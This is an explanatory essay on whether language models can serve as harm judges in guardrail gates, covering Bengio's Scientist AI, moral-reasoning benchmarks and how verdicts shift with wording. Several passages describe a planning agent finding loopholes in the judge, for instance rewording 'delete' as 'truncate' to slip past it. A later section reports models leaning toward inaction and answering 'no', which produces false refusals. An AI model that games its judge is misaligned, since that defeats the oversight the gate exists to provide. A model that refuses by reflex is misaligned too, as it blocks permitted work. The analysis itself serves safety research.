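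Turner's objection about planners that exploit their judges remains largely unanswered. Bengio asks in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* how developers can make sure an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. The 2026 paper leaves deliberately misleading queries for future work. Even an honest Predictor makes errors that a planner could find. The cautious method should make this harder, because a plan has to look safe under every theory the method keeps. But if one neural network estimates the harm under all these theories, a flaw in that network could affect every estimate.

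### Who decides what counts as harm

The 2024 paper shows how an estimate of harm can combine a forecast with a judgment. In slightly simplified form,

P(H | a) = Σ P(s | a) · P(H | s),

where the sum covers every state s that could follow an action a. The term P(s | a) is the outcome predictor's forecast. The term P(H | s) is the probability that a given state counts as harmful, which is a judge's verdict. Training on facts can improve the forecast, but somebody still has to supply the verdict. Bengio and colleagues mention that a language model could do so, "perhaps unreliably". In that case the general-purpose model would still be the judge.

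In the 2026 paper, the researchers leave the definition of harm to people because they consider it a normative decision. They add that a definition able to withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is enough, because only the guardrail uses it and the Predictor doesn't pursue it as a goal.

The gate's decision can still depend on how the designers define harm. Suppose they define it as losing records that the company must keep by law. The retention period is over, so the Predictor correctly puts the probability of harm near zero and the gate allows the deletion. Suppose instead they define it as leaving somebody without a sign-in record they need. A customer whose account was broken into last year may need one, so the Predictor might correctly put the probability at 5 percent, and a gate with a 1 percent limit would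 block the deletion.

A vaguer definition, such as "serious harm to customers", doesn't avoid the choice. The Predictor might give a 70 percent chance that the designers meant a kind of harm with a probability of 0.001, and a 30 percent chance that they meant one with a probability of 0.05. The combined estimate is 0.0157, so the gate refuses. That seems sensibly cautious, but it relies on estimates of what the designers meant, which don't determine what they should have meant.

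A developer also can't just ask the Predictor whether deleting the logs is wrong. The training data would contain moral claims as records of what people said, and Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the Predictor will find the moral truth. Their accuracy argument covers only statements that are definitely true or false. "Most security auditors would object to this deletion" is such a statement, but choosing to consult auditors is another value judgment.

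A probability of harm also leaves out the benefits. If two plans each have a 0.5 percent chance of harm, but one frees 30 gigabytes and the other achieves nothing, a predictor of harm rates them equally. To judge which outcome is better, someone has to decide how much the free space is worth. Bengio told Wiblin that a later version could act as an agent by estimating the chance that each action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal. People would still have to choose those goals and decide what to do when they conflict.

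### What LawZero has built

The slot machine experiment tested the cautious bound, not a trained Predictor. The 2026 paper is theoretical, and gives requirements for rewriting the training data but no finished algorithm. LawZero's *Research* lists a non-technical overview of the design and an experiment on whether existing models detect when researchers disturb their internal activity, but no trained Predictor. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as one researchers were still building.

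According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. Wiblin reports that LawZero had raised about $35 million by the interview, and that training a full-scale system from scratch would cost billions. He also reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice, and fear it will arrive too late because other AI systems are improving so quickly. Bengio replied that the stakes justify trying several approaches, even if this one isn't guaranteed to work.

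*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong forum post responding to an earlier account of the design, objects that a system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building a dangerous agent to do it. This is a problem for an AI adviser, but much less so for a gate that returns only the probability of a specified harm.

The critic's objection about cause and effect is more relevant to a gate. Data may show that servers with deleted logs crash more often, but perhaps administrators delete logs because those servers were already failing. The critic argues that a system can't find the right explanation without either acting or making assumptions about causes. A commenter replied that some useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes usually come before their effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The training data can also include other people's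 experiments. This is probably enough for a common command on a common operating system, but less likely to be enough for a new kind of plan whose consequences nobody has seen yet.

The critic also doubts that developers can train on human text without producing a model that plays human characters. Separating claims from facts is meant to prevent this, and developers could test whether it does without training a new model from scratch. Bengio and colleagues suggest training an existing language model further with their method and looking for improvements in safety and reasoning. For a gate, the useful test would compare that model with the original on the same plans, using the same definition of harm. If the new model missed just as many harms, the case for replacing the general-purpose judge would be much weaker.

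## How accurate the verdicts are and whether they rest on the right reasons

In dozens of studies, researchers have marked language models' moral judgments right or wrong, and the models often do about as well as people. But most of these studies test judgments about something other than a predicted outcome, and some suggest that a model can reach an acceptable verdict without detecting what makes it acceptable.

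### What researchers compare verdicts with

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested language models on ethics. In 52, researchers compared the model's verdicts with reference answers, such as the judgments of crowd workers or experts. In 28, they checked whether the model judged similar cases consistently. In just 10, they checked whether its verdicts were reasonable, meaning within the range sensible people would accept.

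Reference answers are hard to defend when reasonable people disagree. Suppose three administrators agree that the old logs should be deleted only if the server urgently needs the space and nobody needs the logs. One thinks both conditions hold. Another thinks the need for space is urgent but somebody needs the logs, and the third thinks nobody needs the logs but the need for space isn't urgent. Two of the three accept each condition, but two oppose the deletion. Snoswell and colleagues warn that combining people's judgments can produce contradictions like this, and that different ways of combining them give different "right" answers.

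Relying on a single expert avoids the contradiction but makes that person's judgment the standard. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives the example of MedEthEx, an early system that learned from one medical ethicist's answers. It could only approximate what that ethicist would say, and it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model is reasonable, meaning that it avoids indefensible verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. This test would suit a gate fairly well. The gate could block plans that no sensible person would approve and refer contested ones to a person, though somebody would still have to decide who counts as sensible.

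Most of these tests also ask what someone should do, or whether they are to blame, and the answer can differ from a verdict on the outcome. An administrator who deletes the logs after carefully checking that nobody needs them, and turns out to be wrong, isn't much to blame, but the outcome is still bad. A model could do very well on questions of blame and still approve the deletion.

A few tests cover consequences. In one task from ETHICS, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, the model judges which of two short scenarios would be more pleasant for the person in them. The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest, and one person's pleasure is only part of what makes an outcome good.

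*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* comes closer. In one of its three scenarios, an AI agent detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for a legal review. The researchers increased the harm in five steps, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They didn't specify when the agent should act, but an agent that acts on a small leak, waits during a larger one and acts again on a still larger one isn't responding sensibly to the harm. Other versions had a correct answer, because everyone affected and everyone in charge preferred the same option.

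None of the nine frontier models met the study's standards in all three scenarios. Those standards also covered stability when the wording changed, so failing them doesn't show that the models misjudged how bad a spill would be. The models had to choose an action, and a model that only has to assess a described spill might do better.

### High correlation and weak agreement

If models' ratings of outcomes matched people's, that would directly support Barnett's claim that models judge outcomes about as well as people do. An early result suggested a close match. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's in a 2023 study and found a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is the maximum.

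Two sets of ratings can be highly correlated, rising and falling together, and still be far apart. Grizzard and colleagues tested this in 2025 by comparing how GPT-4o and an older OpenAI model rated 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The correlation was again high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

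The invented ratings below follow the same pattern, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Plan | People's average rating | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 95 |
| B | 65 | 85 |
| C | 50 | 70 |
| D | 35 | 20 |
| E | 20 | 5 |

The correlation here is 0.96, and the judge ranks the plans in the same order as people do. If the system only ranks plans, the gaps between the judge's scores and people's ratings don't matter. But a gate that approves everything above 60 would approve plan C, which people rated as neutral. The developer could fix this by raising the threshold to 75, but would first need people's ratings to discover the problem.

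No threshold can separate plans that people rate differently if the judge gives them the same score. This could be a problem, because Grizzard and colleagues also found that the models used only a small part of the rating scale.

An average also doesn't show whose opinions it includes. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which language models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimated those of people elsewhere. If a company has customers in many countries, a model that matches the average opinion in one country may misjudge what customers in the others would accept.

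### Advice that people prefer

Another way to test moral judgment is to ask people whose advice is better. Dillion and colleagues published two such experiments in 2025. In one, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations as slightly more correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of other people. In the other, 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o and from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". They rated GPT-4o's advice higher on almost every measure except nuance, where the difference was not significant. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes an earlier version of the work.

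Scientific American reports a second comparison, this time between advice from GPT-4 and advice from Appiah. University students, ethics experts and 100 people recruited online saw no significant difference in value between the two.

These results are impressive for Barnett's side, but they measure only how good the advice seemed, and good writing may explain some of that impression. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni and colleagues had people compare ten pairs of answers to moral questions, each with one answer by GPT-4 and one by a university student. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's apparent superiority to its style.

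How well an explanation is written doesn't affect a gate that uses only the label "acceptable". When a person reviews a referred plan, a well-written explanation might even make the review worse if it makes a bad verdict more convincing.

### Scoring the reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores the reasoning behind a model's verdict, so it doesn't require a single right verdict for each dilemma. In 59 percent of its 1,000 moral dilemmas, a person wants advice, for example about whether to force down an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In the rest, an AI agent has to make a decision itself, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

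The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma and 23,018 in total. A second expert reviewed each list. Every criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). An answer that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones scores 100, and the reverse scores 0.

For the log deletion, an expert might give +3 for noticing that somebody may need the sign-in records, +2 for suggesting cheaper storage, and −3 for recommending the deletion because nobody will find out. An answer that meets the first criterion and avoids the bad advice, but leaves out the cheaper storage, would earn 6 of the 8 available points, or 75 out of 100. A blank answer would still earn 3 points for avoiding the bad advice.

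Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, decided whether each answer met each criterion. In its worst category, it scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with human graders, on a measure that counts both wrongly credited and wrongly denied criteria. GPT-5 scored 77 but cost about 80 times as much.

The main results cover 14 models on 500 of the dilemmas. The researchers scored the reasoning each model produced before its final answer, or a summary of it where the developer didn't release the full text.

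| What the criteria reward | Average share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% |
| Weighing considerations against one another | 47.9% |
| Helping someone choose what to do | 50.1% |
| Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 81.1% |

The criteria for avoiding harm concern the model's own advice, and an answer can satisfy a negative criterion by not mentioning the subject. The high score on them therefore doesn't show that a model would notice harm in an outcome description.

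One failure the researchers describe is more relevant to judging outcomes. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the possibility that students who rely on the tutor will think less independently and then do worse in their next tournament. GPT-5 mini noticed it. A judge that misses links like this could read that the old sign-in records will be gone and not realize that the company couldn't investigate a break-in without them.

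Larger models didn't reliably score higher than smaller ones from the same developer. This may be partly because smaller models often wrote longer reasoning, which gave them more chances to meet a criterion. Scores were also almost unrelated to performance in mathematics, coding or general reasoning (correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22), so a developer can't assume that the best coding model will be the best judge.

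It is hard to say how bad a score of 50 or 60 is. Experts also wrote what they considered high-quality analyses of 30 dilemmas, with one group arguing for each conclusion. The two groups' analyses averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect. The similar averages suggest that the scoring doesn't favor a particular conclusion. But their distance from 1 also shows that a careful philosopher writing about 500 words will miss much of what other philosophers consider important.

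A separate set of 150 dilemmas tested whether models could reason within a given moral theory. The models' average scores were 65.9 for Kant's ethics of duty, 64.8 for Bentham's utilitarianism, and 56.7 for a theory that bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. Developers usually put their own standard in the judge's prompt, so they should check how well the model applies that standard.

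### Asking for the checklist

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that *MoReBench* gave people and models different tasks, since the philosophers listed considerations while the models wrote open answers. A model may be able to identify a consideration and still leave it out of an answer. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write their own scoring criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, and used gpt-oss-120b to check how much of the philosophers' lists each model's criteria covered.

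| Model | Human list covered by the model's list | Score for the model's open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 83.1% | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 81.2% | 54.4 |

This suggests that we could easily improve a judge by having it list everything that might matter before it gives a verdict. The prepared questions in Herd's review serve a similar purpose. But Zhu and Lazar compared lists with open answers, so they didn't show that making a list first leads to better verdicts.

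They also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too strict. Under *MoReBench*'s own instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 judged that 44 percent of the criteria broke this rule and proposed new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. With the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The small models' results make these numbers harder to interpret. Llama 3.2 has only 3 billion parameters, yet its lists covered 81 percent of the human considerations. The larger Llama model's lists covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify most of what matters. But a long list of general points, such as who would be affected and what the law requires, might cover much of the human list for almost any dilemma. Grading a list that the model wrote for a different dilemma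 would test this. If that list covered 70 percent, a result of 89 percent would be much less impressive.

Rewriting the criteria to be more general raises the same doubt, because general criteria are easier to meet. With the new criteria, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. The original criteria may well have been unfair, but the new ones barely separate these two models, so they are little help in choosing a judge.

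Language models did most of the marking too. GPT-5.4, one of the models under test, judged which considerations appeared only in the human list or only in the model's. By this count, the models' lists contained 2.26 times as many unique considerations as the human lists, and GPT-5.4 had the highest ratio, at 4.44. Zhu and Lazar counted a consideration as unique only when a separate measure of similarity in meaning gave the same result, which should reduce any bias. But Kohli found that models often make the same mistakes, so having people mark a sample would make the result more convincing.

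The count also gives a reason for caution about using models to judge outcomes, because relative to people, the models added least on consequences, harms and benefits. Across 11 models, the human lists had 917 such considerations that the models' lists lacked, and the models' lists had 878 that the human lists lacked. Much of the models' overall lead came from points about how to reason well, such as the need for the reasoning to connect to the conclusion (816 from models against 102 from people). People more often named particular effects, like the loss of an audit trail. They contributed more on careers, money or reputation (152 against 85) and on institutions or the public (198 against 135).

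These figures show that a longer list can still lack the consequence that matters. They don't show that models are generally worse than people at thinking of consequences, because Zhu and Lazar chose 100 dilemmas where the human lists seemed to have the most to add. A gate also depends on the recommendation following from the considerations on the list, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method can't properly test this.

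### Finding what matters in a long description

The dilemmas in these tests usually contain little irrelevant detail. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested cases that contain more of it. They asked six models and ordinary people to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Other people then compared pairs of answers.

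From these comparisons, the researchers estimated a skill β for each source of answers. The probability that an answer from source i beats one from source j is

1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)),

with β set to 0 for ordinary people.

The first experiment used 12 short cases from earlier studies. In one, a technology reviewer has to decide whether to publicly criticize a new product they found to be poor and possibly harmful. GPT-4o had a β of 0.33 on identifying relevant features, so its answers would beat a human answer about 58 percent of the time. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks.

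For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases that avoided morally loaded words and included irrelevant details. This time, three of the six models were significantly worse than people at finding the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of beating a human answer fell from about 53 to 41 percent (β fell from 0.14 to −0.35). Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash were also worse at weighing the features. No model was significantly worse at explaining why the features it had found mattered or at reaching a conclusion.

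The study has some serious limits. The new cases were noisier and unfamiliar, so the models may have done better in the first experiment partly because they had seen its cases in training. The researchers picked the best human answer for each case, so the human standard was higher than average. The people comparing the answers also rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than anyone else's, so either the philosophers had no advantage on these cases or the raters couldn't recognize it. Much stronger models have since replaced all six, and may do better.

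Even so, the experiment gives a reason to test whether a judge can pick out the morally relevant facts from irrelevant detail. Kilov and colleagues point out that whoever writes a tidy case has already made part of the moral judgment, by leaving out irrelevant details and choosing verbs such as "steal" or "save". An outcome predictor does the same when it writes, "This will destroy the audit trail." A different predictor might list 200 deleted files, the change in free space and the programs that will restart. The judge would then have to recognize which files contain the audit trail and why losing it matters.

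A longer outcome description is less likely to leave out something important, but it makes the important thing harder to find. A judge tested on short, tidy descriptions could score much higher than it would on three pages of technical detail from a real predictor. Developers should test the judge on descriptions from the predictor it will work with, including the irrelevant details.

Snoswell and colleagues found that only one paper out of 69 gave models a raw stream of information, and they say that presenting tidy cases does "99% of the work on behalf of the model". Only three papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. That ability would be useful at a gate, where asking whether anyone still needs the logs can prevent a mistake that the model would make if it had to guess. In Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than people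 at identifying what further information would help, but worse at finding what mattered in the text it had.

### Moral performance and moral competence

In 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, argued in *Nature* that acceptable answers don't show that a model has moral competence. They distinguish *moral performance*, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from *moral competence*, which is giving those answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate. This explanation comes from UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, which drew on the philosopher Joshua May, a coauthor of the paper.

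A model may give a good answer because its training data included the question and a discussion of it. Haas and colleagues therefore want tests with unfamiliar cases, such as one involving artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. They also want researchers to change one detail of a case at a time. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, so a competent model should change its verdict when the party is added to the case, but not when only the day of the week is changed.

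They argue that competence matters because it is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. A test can cover only a small fraction of the plans a judge will see, and a judge that responds to the right considerations is more likely to judge the rest well.

Zhu and Lazar accept that performance and competence are different, but say researchers have overstated the evidence that models reason badly. They argue that models can identify relevant facts and turn them into moral considerations, and that this is an essential part of competence, though not all of it. They also say their results don't show whether models reach their judgments for the right reasons. The two papers are therefore compatible, because a model may identify nearly every consideration a philosopher would list and still base its verdict on something else.

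Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, draw a similar distinction more formally. One task is to predict P(j | q, π), the distribution of judgments j that a population π would give on a moral question q. The other is to produce a judgment with a justification that validly derives it from a moral theory and the relevant features of the case. A model can do either without the other. For example, it might correctly predict that 70 percent of administrators would object to deleting the logs but give a bad argument for the objection.

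In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a model's reasons don't match its choices. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem, and used language models to sort more than 600 responses into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The stages run from avoiding punishment, through following society's rules, to applying universal principles. About 86 percent of responses fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20 percent for people.

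Most models gave reasons that broadly matched their choices. But some, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, tended to give high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. The mismatch was smallest in large models trained for reasoning, such as DeepSeek R1.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, and people at different stages can support the same choice. Someone might refuse to steal food because they fear prison or because they respect other people's rights. A choice therefore probably doesn't have a stage of its own. The researchers also didn't check the language models' labels against human ones. They concede that developers train models to use the kind of language that Kohlberg's scheme ranks highest, which may make their argument circular.

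The study is more useful as a warning against evaluating models by their explanations. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17 on the six-stage scale. If nearly every model's explanations mention dignity and universal principles, a developer can't use that language to tell which models judge well.

### When accuracy is enough

The judge's reasons hardly matter for some gates. Suppose a judge has assessed 10,000 log cleanups on a company's servers, and administrators have agreed with nearly every verdict. If future cleanups are similar and the predictor keeps describing them the same way, the company can rely on that record without knowing how the judge reached its verdicts.

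The record is less reassuring when the plans change. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 plans, 100 are harmful, and the word "delete" appears in 95 of the harmful plans and 36 of the acceptable ones. A judge that rejects every plan containing that word would make 41 mistakes, for an accuracy of 95.9 percent. Another judge might reach the same accuracy by considering whether somebody will lose records they need. If a company switches to a tool that "truncates" log files, the first judge will miss the harm every time, while the second has a good chance of catching it.

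The first judge would also be far easier to exploit, because a planner that keeps revising rejected plans could arrive at the word "truncate" without trying to deceive.

The reasons behind a verdict also matter when someone acts on the explanation. If the judge's stated reason for rejecting a deletion is that it would destroy the audit trail, the planner can archive the logs first and try again. But if the word "delete" caused the rejection, archiving the logs won't change the verdict, while rewording the plan will. Snoswell and colleagues found no paper in their survey that tested whether a model's stated reasons produced its verdicts.

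A developer can test whether a judge's verdicts rest on the right reasons, without trusting its explanations, with a method that Haas and colleagues recommend. The judge reads pairs of outcome descriptions that differ in one fact. Its verdict on deleting the logs should change if complete copies exist elsewhere and stay the same if the server has a different name. The judge that looks for the word "delete" would fail the pair about the copies, even though it got 95.9 percent of the original plans right.

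## Whether the verdict changes when only the description changes

A judge that decides for the right reasons should give the same verdict when the wording changes but the facts don't. This matters for a gate because the predictor, or even the planner, could describe the same outcome in many ways. For example, either could write that 97 percent of the sign-in records will survive the log deletion, or that 3 percent will be lost.

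PsyPost reports an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4 answer as 500 invented clinicians. Seventy-five percent of the answers recommended a lung cancer operation when the researchers described it with survival statistics, but only 12 percent did when they described it with mortality statistics. A gate that behaved like this would be useless, though GPT-4 is an old model and may have been imitating a bias that real clinicians have.

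### When wording is evidence

A judge can be right to change its verdict when only the description changes, because word choice can be evidence about facts the description leaves out. Suppose a predictor uses the word "permanently" in 60 percent of its descriptions of harmful deletions and 30 percent of its descriptions of acceptable ones. The word then doubles the odds of harm, so a probability of 1 percent becomes about 2 percent, and the judge should be slightly more cautious. But if an editor adds the word for style, it carries no information about harm, and the verdict should stay the same. The word also stops being useful evidence if planners trained to get favorable verdicts have learned to avoid it.

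In general, changing the description should not change the verdict if the outcome is equally likely to be harmful given either description. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so researchers either make edits that seem irrelevant to whether the outcome is harmful or check whether the same edits also change people's verdicts.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied changes that could reasonably matter. They used 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. Some versions spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, others described the victims' suffering vividly, and others replaced strangers with family. Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. The 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas shifted by 8.3 points when the benefits were spelled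 out, 10.5 when the suffering was described vividly, and 12.2 when family replaced strangers.

A shift of this size therefore doesn't show that a model judges worse than people do. Replacing a stranger with a relative changes the facts, whether or not that change should affect the verdict. Adding "terrified screams" tells the reader much less, since anyone would assume that hostages are frightened. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas also didn't necessarily shift as people did.

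### Retelling the same dilemma

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measures how often rewording alone changes a model's verdict. It uses 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts date from January to March 2025, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. A model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict.

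Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways. Three were surface edits, such as removing a sentence or mentioning the weather. Two changed the point of view. One of these retold the story about "the main person", and the other kept the first person but dropped the forum's customary phrases. The other six added a short persuasive cue. Four other models then gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts.

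The researchers gave each model every original post three times to measure how often its verdict changed without any change to the post, and used the most common verdict for comparison. Two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict, although a few had small faults such as an awkwardly placed sentence.

| Model | Original posts with differing verdicts over three runs | Verdicts changed by surface edits | Verdicts changed by persuasive cues | Verdicts changed by a new point of view |
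|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

On average, surface edits changed verdicts about as often as rerunning identical text did. GPT-4.1 was an exception. It was the most consistent model on identical text but changed its verdict after 7.3 percent of surface edits. Changing the point of view had a much larger effect on every model.

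The third-person rewrite changed 27.3 percent of verdicts, but the rewrite that kept the first person still changed 21.3 percent. The first-person rewrite mainly replaced the forum's phrases with ordinary ones, such as "Am I at fault?" The researchers also adapted the models' instructions to each version. Much of the effect may therefore come from the forum's conventions, which the models would have learned in training, rather than from the change of narrator.

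Some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a new point of view can subtly change how intentional an act seems. A third-person account also hides that the narrator is a party to the dispute, which a careful reader would take into account.

Still, the result gives developers another reason to test a judge on descriptions from the predictor it will work with. The judge may reach different verdicts on engineers' informal notes ("we lose the January sign-ins") than on formal reports of the same facts.

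How much a flip matters depends on which labels it switches between. Across all the rewrites, 58 percent of flips changed whether the narrator was at fault, while the rest only changed who else was to blame, for example from the narrator alone to everyone. Flips that changed whether the narrator was at fault made up 28 percent of the total for GPT-4.1 and 78 percent for Qwen2.5. Flips of this kind would affect a gate that only allows or refuses, so the same overall flip rate can do much more damage with one model than with another.

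### Persuasive cues and close cases

The persuasive cues had modest effects. Adding a sentence such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone by 4.3 percentage points. Adding a sentence in which narrators defended themselves was expected to lower that share but raised it by 1.9 points.

In one post, a man had tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea. Three of the four models blamed no one when he ended by asking whether he was in the wrong. Those three blamed him when he ended instead with "I don't think I did anything wrong here".

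That may not be an error, because a person's willingness to question their own behavior is some evidence, though weak, of how they treat others. It is much weaker evidence about an outcome. A planner's confidence that deleting the logs is fine doesn't affect whether the January records will exist afterward, which is another reason not to show the judge the planner's commentary.

Rewording changed verdicts most often in cases where the model was already undecided. The researchers measured this by having each model judge 200 of the original posts 15 times and calculating the normalized entropy,

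NE = −(1 / ln 5) Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k. This is 0 if the model always gives the same verdict and 1 if all five verdicts are equally common. A model that gives one verdict 12 times and another 3 times scores about 0.31. At a score of 0.05, the estimated chance that a rewrite would change the verdict was 15 to 25 percent, depending on the model. At 0.4, it was 35 to 55 percent.

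Verdicts that blamed no one were the least stable. The paper gives two figures for how often they flipped, 30.2 and 54.0 percent, but both are far above the 8.9 percent for verdicts that blamed the other party.

If wording only changes the verdict in cases where either verdict is defensible, it may do little harm unless the stakes are high. For example, a plan might be hard to judge because it would prevent an expensive crash but destroy the only evidence of a break-in. A few words in the description could then decide which loss the company suffers. Repeated disagreement between verdicts on differently worded descriptions of the same plan can at least serve as a warning.

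### Asking the same question in another format

The developer's instructions can also affect the verdict. On 100 of the original posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 percent of verdicts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5 percent. Across a sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, the verdicts from two structured formats matched only 67.6 percent of the time.

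With no instructions, the models gave ordinary advice, and 55.0 percent of verdicts changed. The share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent. However, another language model had to sort this advice into verdicts, and two people doing the same task agreed on only 66.1 percent of a sample. Some of the changes may therefore be sorting errors.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that format affects verdicts more than content edits do. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they sampled cases for the format test so that four kinds of verdict were equally common. In the full collection, 55.6 percent of verdicts blamed the other party, which is the most stable kind. The format test therefore had a larger share of verdicts that flip easily.

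Even smaller changes to the format can matter. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as simple as relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". The length of the answer can matter too. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, had five small models either choose an action in everyday dilemmas or write 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of importance. The values the choices favored correlated only weakly with those that came first in the arguments. A developer may therefore learn little about the priorities behind a judge's one-word verdicts by reading its long explanations.

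### Answering no and doing nothing

Some wording effects push verdicts in a predictable direction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The first experiment gave 285 Americans and the models 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems about cooperation (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In the dilemmas, the models showed a stronger preference for inaction, called *omission bias*, than people did.

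A second experiment, with 474 people, used logically equivalent versions of the same questions, and the models also leaned toward answering "no". A third used everyday conflicts based on Reddit posts. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the gap between "yes" and "no" answers was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the models. The models chose to help others 99.25 percent of the time on average when helping required no action, and about half the time when it required action. People chose to help about half the time in both cases.

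A tendency to answer "no" makes a gate err on the side of caution only for some questions. It causes false alarms if the question is "Is this outcome acceptable?" but missed harms if the question is "Is this outcome harmful?"

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested omission bias with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend can end its suffering by killing it. In one version, the friend is waiting for the driver's approval, and the model has to say whether the driver should give it. In the other, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model has to say whether the driver should intervene. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer suffering in the first version and dead in the second, so the answers can't reflect a preference about what happens to the deer.

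The same thing could happen on the server. An agent might propose deleting the logs, or a scheduled job might be due to delete them tonight unless the agent cancels it. A judge that tells the agent to do nothing in both cases saves the logs only in the first.

The eight models chose inaction in both versions of a pair at rates ranging from 6.3 to 55.0 percent. Larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49.1 percent with 8 billion parameters and 11.0 percent with 70 billion. Choosing to act in both versions is just as inconsistent about the outcome, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the lowest rate of choosing inaction in both, did that 22.7 percent of the time.

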